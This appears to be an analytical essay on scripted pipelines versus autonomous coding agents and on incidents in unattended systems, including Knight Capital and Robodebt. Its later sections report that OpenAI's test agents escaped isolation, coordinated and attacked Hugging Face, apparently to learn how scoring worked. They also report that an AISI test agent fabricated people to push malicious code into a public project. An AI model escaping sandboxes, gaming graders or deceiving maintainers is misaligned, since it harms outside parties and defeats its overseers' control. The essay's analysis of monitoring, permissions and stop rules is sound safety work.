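The post is a developer's account, not a measurement. It has no data on how often the problems occur, and its figure of 35 out of 50 items is an illustration. Anthropic also benefits when customers use workflows, which it says often consume more tokens. The claim about early stopping is still plausible, because the agent in the Enron experiment also left most of its emails unread, and *LLM-as-Code* describes the same problem.

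Only early stopping is a direct reason to put the loop in code. Giving each subtask or review a fresh context addresses the other two problems, and an agent in charge of the work can do that as well as a script.

The post also explains why a model should write the script. A developer who writes a general-purpose workflow has to allow for every case in advance, so the result tends to be generic, whereas a model can write one for the task at hand. In the earlier example, a procedure that cost $500 to build paid for itself after 2,000 uses. If a model can write an adequate one for $5 (again an invented figure), it pays for itself after 20. Fixed control is then affordable even for one-off jobs, if they contain enough similar items.

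### When the agents choose their own tasks

Claude Code also offers the opposite arrangement. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes "agent teams", in which a lead agent divides a project, assigns the parts and supervises the other agents. Anthropic labels the feature experimental and leaves it off by default. Its documentation suggests teams for a handful of agents and scripts for dozens or hundreds.

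In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a February 2026 project that gave agents even more freedom. Sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, without a lead agent. A simple script restarted each agent in an endless loop, and the agent decided what to work on. Each agent claimed a task by saving a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the later one to pick another.

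| | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Instances at once | Up to 64 | 16 |
| What chose the next item | A script | Each agent |
| Duration | 11 days | Two weeks |
| Cost at API prices | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Main check | Bun's existing tests | Compiler test suites, later also comparison with an established compiler |
| What the person changed during the project | Workflows and reviewers' instructions | Tests and the division of work |

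The projects used different models for different jobs, so the costs do not show which design is more efficient.

The agents produced about 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions. Their compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. However, the compiler relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off.

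The agents chose their own tasks, which worked well while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. A script could have assigned the tests just as easily. The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. This was one large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, and sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

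Carlini solved the problem by changing the test so that it compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then worked, the fault had to be in a file outside the selection. Different agents could now look for different bugs in different files. The run became parallel again only after a person found a way to split the task, which the agents had not done themselves.

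Carlini intervened in other ways too. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic tests that blocked such changes. Because Claude would spend hours running tests, he added a faster option that ran a 1% or 10% sample. He also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code. He put most of his effort into the agents' environment and did not direct their individual steps, much as Sumner put most of his effort into the loops. Opus 4.6 is now several releases old, and newer models may need less of this help.

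In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* (October 2026), Wesley ter Haar, an executive at the advertising group Monks, says the group's coding agents have worked for 36 to 48 hours at a time without making mistakes. Staff write the requirements before a run, and the agents then divide the work, test it against the requirements and review one another's code. Until a few months earlier, developers had to write detailed instructions for dividing the work, but ter Haar says current models "spin up their own agentic setup".

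If that is right, developers no longer need to design the outer control for such projects. But the evidence is one executive's description, which does not state how many tasks were completed or explain how anyone established that there were no mistakes. The article also does not say what the "setup" consists of. A model can organise its own work by assigning tasks turn by turn or by writing a workflow script, but if it writes a script, ordinary software controls most of the run.

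The same article describes a case where unattended output was of little use. The agents at Monks can produce 50 marketing ideas in ten minutes, and most are acceptable when the request is conventional. When marketers ask for something bolder, perhaps five of the 50 are good, and finding them can take more time than they are worth. The coding agents can test their work against written requirements, but Monks relies on experts to recognise a good bold idea, so those experts limit throughput however the agents organise themselves.

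### AlphaEvolve and search by script

A job can explore widely without letting a model control the exploration. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Code selects some earlier candidates from a database and puts them into a prompt.
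2. A model proposes changes to one of them.
3. The scoring program runs the new version.
4. Code stores the version and its score, so that later prompts can build on it.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind calls a coding agent, is in the terms used here a fixed pipeline with a great deal of adaptivity, because developers wrote the loop and the selection rules in advance and the model only proposes changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. The results got worse when its developers removed the feedback from earlier candidates and always started from the same program, so the scripted loop did benefit from reacting to earlier results.

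A search of this kind depends on automatic scores, so it could be used to try thousands of factory scheduling rules but not to judge the bold marketing ideas at Monks.

### Five runs a day with approval at the end

Holloran, a software developer, keeps a human gate but moves it to the end of the work. In a post dated December 1, 2026, Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer that starts Claude Code five times a day to work on eight of his projects. An agent that he calls the orchestrator lists the tasks in a fixed order of priority:

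1. Projects whose main version fails its tests.
2. Pull requests that fail their tests.
3. Pull requests on which Holloran has commented.
4. Open requests for fixes and features, starting with the most urgent.
5. Ideas for improvements left over from earlier work.

The orchestrator gives each task to a worker agent with a fresh copy of the project. The worker writes the code, runs the project's checks and sends its changes to a separate instance of a stronger model for review. It repeats this until the reviewer finds no more issues, and then opens a pull request. The reviewer sees only the changes because, in Holloran's experience, a model that reviews its own work in the same context mostly agrees with itself.

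The orchestrator is an agent, but Holloran has left it little to decide. A script could check which tests fail and sort requests by label, so it could probably produce most of the same queue. Holloran did not compare the two designs. The workers have more to decide, because they must find out what each fix or feature requires.

Nothing merges without Holloran's approval, because the agents use an account that can open pull requests but not approve or merge them. He receives a review request only after all the automatic tests have passed. When a task depends on a decision he has to make, the orchestrator writes the question in a file instead of guessing. Of the three jobs a person may do in a workflow, Holloran still approves the work and makes some of the choices, while the agents do much of the repair.

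This arrangement lets the agents work while Holloran sleeps, but his reviewing time still limits how much he can merge. One run opened 36 pull requests, and he merged 33 within a few hours. The 92% acceptance rate reflects one person's judgement of a system he built, and he does not report how many changes later needed repair. If "a few hours" means three hours of continuous review, he spent an average of five minutes on each pull request. At that pace, five such runs a day would require 15 hours of review.

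## Incidents in unattended systems

Holloran's agents cannot merge anything themselves, so when they do bad work overnight, he loses only the time he spends rejecting it. Many unattended systems act without review, so their mistakes take effect at once and accumulate until someone stops the run.

### How mistakes add up

A simple measure of exposure is the number of wrong results that a system produces before anyone notices:

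*E* = *r* × *p* × *t*

Here *r* is the number of items per hour, *p* the share that are wrong and *t* the number of hours before anyone notices.

Suppose a company's pipeline routes 500 letters an hour from 5 p.m. until staff return at 9 a.m. (all figures are invented). A developer has entered the wrong department for refunds, and a tenth of the letters ask for one. By morning, the pipeline has misdirected 500 × 0.1 × 16 = 800 letters. If an agent routes the letters instead and misjudges a tenth of them, it also misdirects 800, because the total depends on the volume, the error rate and the hours unattended, not on whether a developer or an agent chooses the steps.

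A clerk who approves each letter reduces the number sent per hour, the share sent with errors, and the time before someone notices a pattern in the errors. If 10% of the drafts contain errors, a clerk who reviews 200 an hour, catches 80% of the errors and spots the pattern after an hour lets through 200 × 0.02 × 1 = 4 faulty letters.

The total loss is *E* times *L*, where *L* is the loss per error from the rule for when review is worthwhile. This assumes that the errors are about equally harmful, that they do not cause one another, and that whoever notices them can stop the run.

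### One wrong rule, repeated

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million through an error in ordinary code. Its router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. New router code reused a setting that had once switched on an older function, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. On that server, the setting still started the old function. The function had once stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares without retesting the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded.

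The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The trades cost Knight over $10 million for each minute the router ran. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Human approval of the 212 incoming orders would not have helped, because all of them were genuine and the error arose afterwards, when the software split them. The system did have some human oversight. Before the market opened, it sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees then saw large positions building up, but their screen showed no limits and raised no alarm. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. While looking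 for the cause, its technicians removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started the old function on those too.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no software enforced it. The positions reached about $6.65 billion. At their average rate of growth, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

For years, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a wrong rule to find welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported each fortnight. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match the person's reports, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

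*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that the method assumed steady earnings throughout the year. A student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The system would average this to $500 a fortnight and treat the student's 13 truthful reports of no income as false.

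The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging did not produce accurate results. It also described business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

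A clerk who checked only the division would have approved the debts, because the arithmetic was correct. Finding the error required evidence from outside the system, such as payslips.

People also noticed the problem long before the Robodebt scheme ended. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that officials warned in early 2015, before the launch, that the plan might need a change in the law. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The scheme still had about two thirds of its life to run. An estimate of exposure is realistic only if *t* runs until someone with the power to stop the system does so.

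### Steps that nobody specified

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). It had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions.

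OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available in a version with more safeguards.

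Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Many of their tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among these unsolved ones. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

Most of the agents already had an answer that the scoring would have accepted, because the scoring did not check how they had obtained it. A validator that checks only the final answer can therefore pass a result reached by forbidden means, and it cannot detect what else the agent did along the way.

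The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

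These runs also took place under unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents to leave outside people and systems alone. A faulty prompt made some tasks appear impossible, but agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### From the first warning to the stop

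| Incident | Source of the harmful step | First known warning | Stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Old code that still ran on one server | 8:01 a.m. | About 10:15 a.m. | Over 2 hours |
| Robodebt | A rule that officials had chosen | Early 2015 | November 2019 | Nearly 5 years |
| Hugging Face | Agents | Late May 2026 | July 19–20, 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| AISI | Agents | July 28, 2026 | July 28, 2026 | Within an hour |

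In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI staff traced the activity to a security test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity disabled a shared service on July 4. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws and resumed testing on July 7, the day before the agents began the activity that led to the attack. It began shutting down the tests only after another alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

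AISI acted much faster once it had a warning, but by then its agents had been misbehaving since July 25. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that the most serious case lasted 34.5 hours. The warning came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran.

In three of the four cases, the warning came before most of the damage, but people missed it or did not act on it. A faster alert will not reduce the damage unless someone is responsible for reading it and someone has the authority to stop the run.

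### Matching the safeguard to the failure

If a system carries out a specified step wrongly many times, a small sample is likely to reveal the error. A sample of *n* items contains at least one wrong result with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of results that are wrong. If a tenth of the letters are misdirected, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including one. At 18 seconds a letter, the clerk could check that many in under nine minutes. If the clerk did so after the first hour and stopped the run, the company would have about 50 misdirected letters instead of 800. The clerk must compare the labels with the letters, because checking them against the faulty rule would not reveal the error.

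Rate limits reduce *r*, and automatic stop rules reduce *t*. Knight's router needed a rule that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones and halted the router when they did not match. The SEC found that Knight had neither the comparison nor a way to halt the router. Such a rule does not need a model, and a person could not replace it in a system that fast.

Sampling is less likely to catch a step that nobody specified, because such a step may happen only once. An auditor who read 12 of AISI's 122 runs would have had about a 10% chance of picking the one with the most serious attempt, and would have read it only after the agent had contacted the maintainer. A single such action can also do far more harm than a misdirected letter, so the number of errors is a poor measure of the damage.

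Limiting an agent's permissions before it starts is safer. An agent that can only read customer records cannot issue a refund, even if it tries to. Another restriction is to require approval for write operations, as the Azure platform does. AISI now plans to require a specific reason for giving agents internet access and to introduce monitoring that can block actions during a test.

Restrictions can fail too. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a shared service that had one, and they exploited flaws in that service. OpenAI has since begun adding several independent barriers, so that a flaw in one is not enough to let agents out. It is also developing a tool to quickly stop all tests of a given type.

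Some safeguards suit both kinds of failure. A stop rule that limits how long an agent can work would probably have helped at OpenAI, where agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message exchange. A developer can also make it acceptable for an agent to report that it cannot finish, which addresses one of the causes, since the agents in OpenAI's test rarely gave up on a task. AISI is adding checks that its tasks have a legitimate solution.

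### Whether a fixed pipeline is safer unattended

A pipeline without agents can take only steps that developers can test beforehand and cap. Knight's router could still send millions of unwanted orders, but it had no way to fabricate people who would defend them.

These advantages help only if developers use them. Knight could have retested the old function in 2005 but did not. Testing would also have missed Robodebt's main fault, income averaging, if the testers had accepted the method as correct. A person or an agent with more discretion might have asked for payslips when the figures looked odd, but an agent might equally have followed its instructions and averaged everyone's income.

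The two systems without agents did far more known damage than the agents in the two tests. This doesn't mean pipelines are more dangerous in general, because both systems were in real use, where Knight's router could trade on the stock market and Robodebt could demand money from the public. But fixing a system's steps in advance isn't enough to make it safe to leave alone. How much harm it can do depends on what those steps can change and how quickly someone can stop them.

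A fixed sequence offers even less protection if its steps are agents. In both security tests, people chose the tasks and software started an agent on each, but each agent could still choose harmful actions within its task.

The items also affected one another. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and assigned one another work. In the AISI test, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. An error in one letter's label cannot spread in this way. When agents can influence one another, *p* may rise during the run. If it does, an estimate of *E* from the first few items will be too low.

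A company that uses an agent in one stage of a pipeline and wants the pipeline to stay predictable has to restrict what the agent can do in that stage. BLAgent's file search is a fairly safe example, because the agent could only inspect and rank a short list of candidate files. If the same agent could also run commands and reach the internet, the scripted stages before and after it would do little to contain it. The company would also need to isolate the agents from one another, including in the services they share.

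### Why the reports cannot give comparative rates

None of these reports shows whether agents or pipelines fail more often. A failure rate requires the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, and nobody publishes that number for unattended systems in general. Incidents also become public for particular reasons, such as a regulator's investigation, a large loss or a company's decision to disclose, so a pipeline that mislabels letters for a month may never be reported.

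In the AISI report, unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with other models. These figures come from a single exercise with internet access and without the usual filters. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and it did not run a pipeline for comparison.

In the Hugging Face incident, 700 agents joined the attack, but the total number of agents is given only as "tens of thousands". The share that joined would be 3.5% if the total was 20,000 and 0.8% if it was 90,000. OpenAI withheld some quantities from the published version, and the outside researchers concentrated on July 7 to 13. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and they warn that these agents made mistakes. The attackers encouraged one another, so it would be wrong to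 treat them as 700 independent failures.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when it used the instructions and surrounding software from its products. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Still, a rate from a test without those safeguards does not show how likely agents are to do this in ordinary use.

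It is also unclear what to count. Knight's loss could be counted as one missed server, 212 badly handled orders or 4 million unwanted trades. AISI's incident could be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one main failure, since most of the actions were part of a single agent's effort. Either design can look far more error-prone than the other, depending on the choice.
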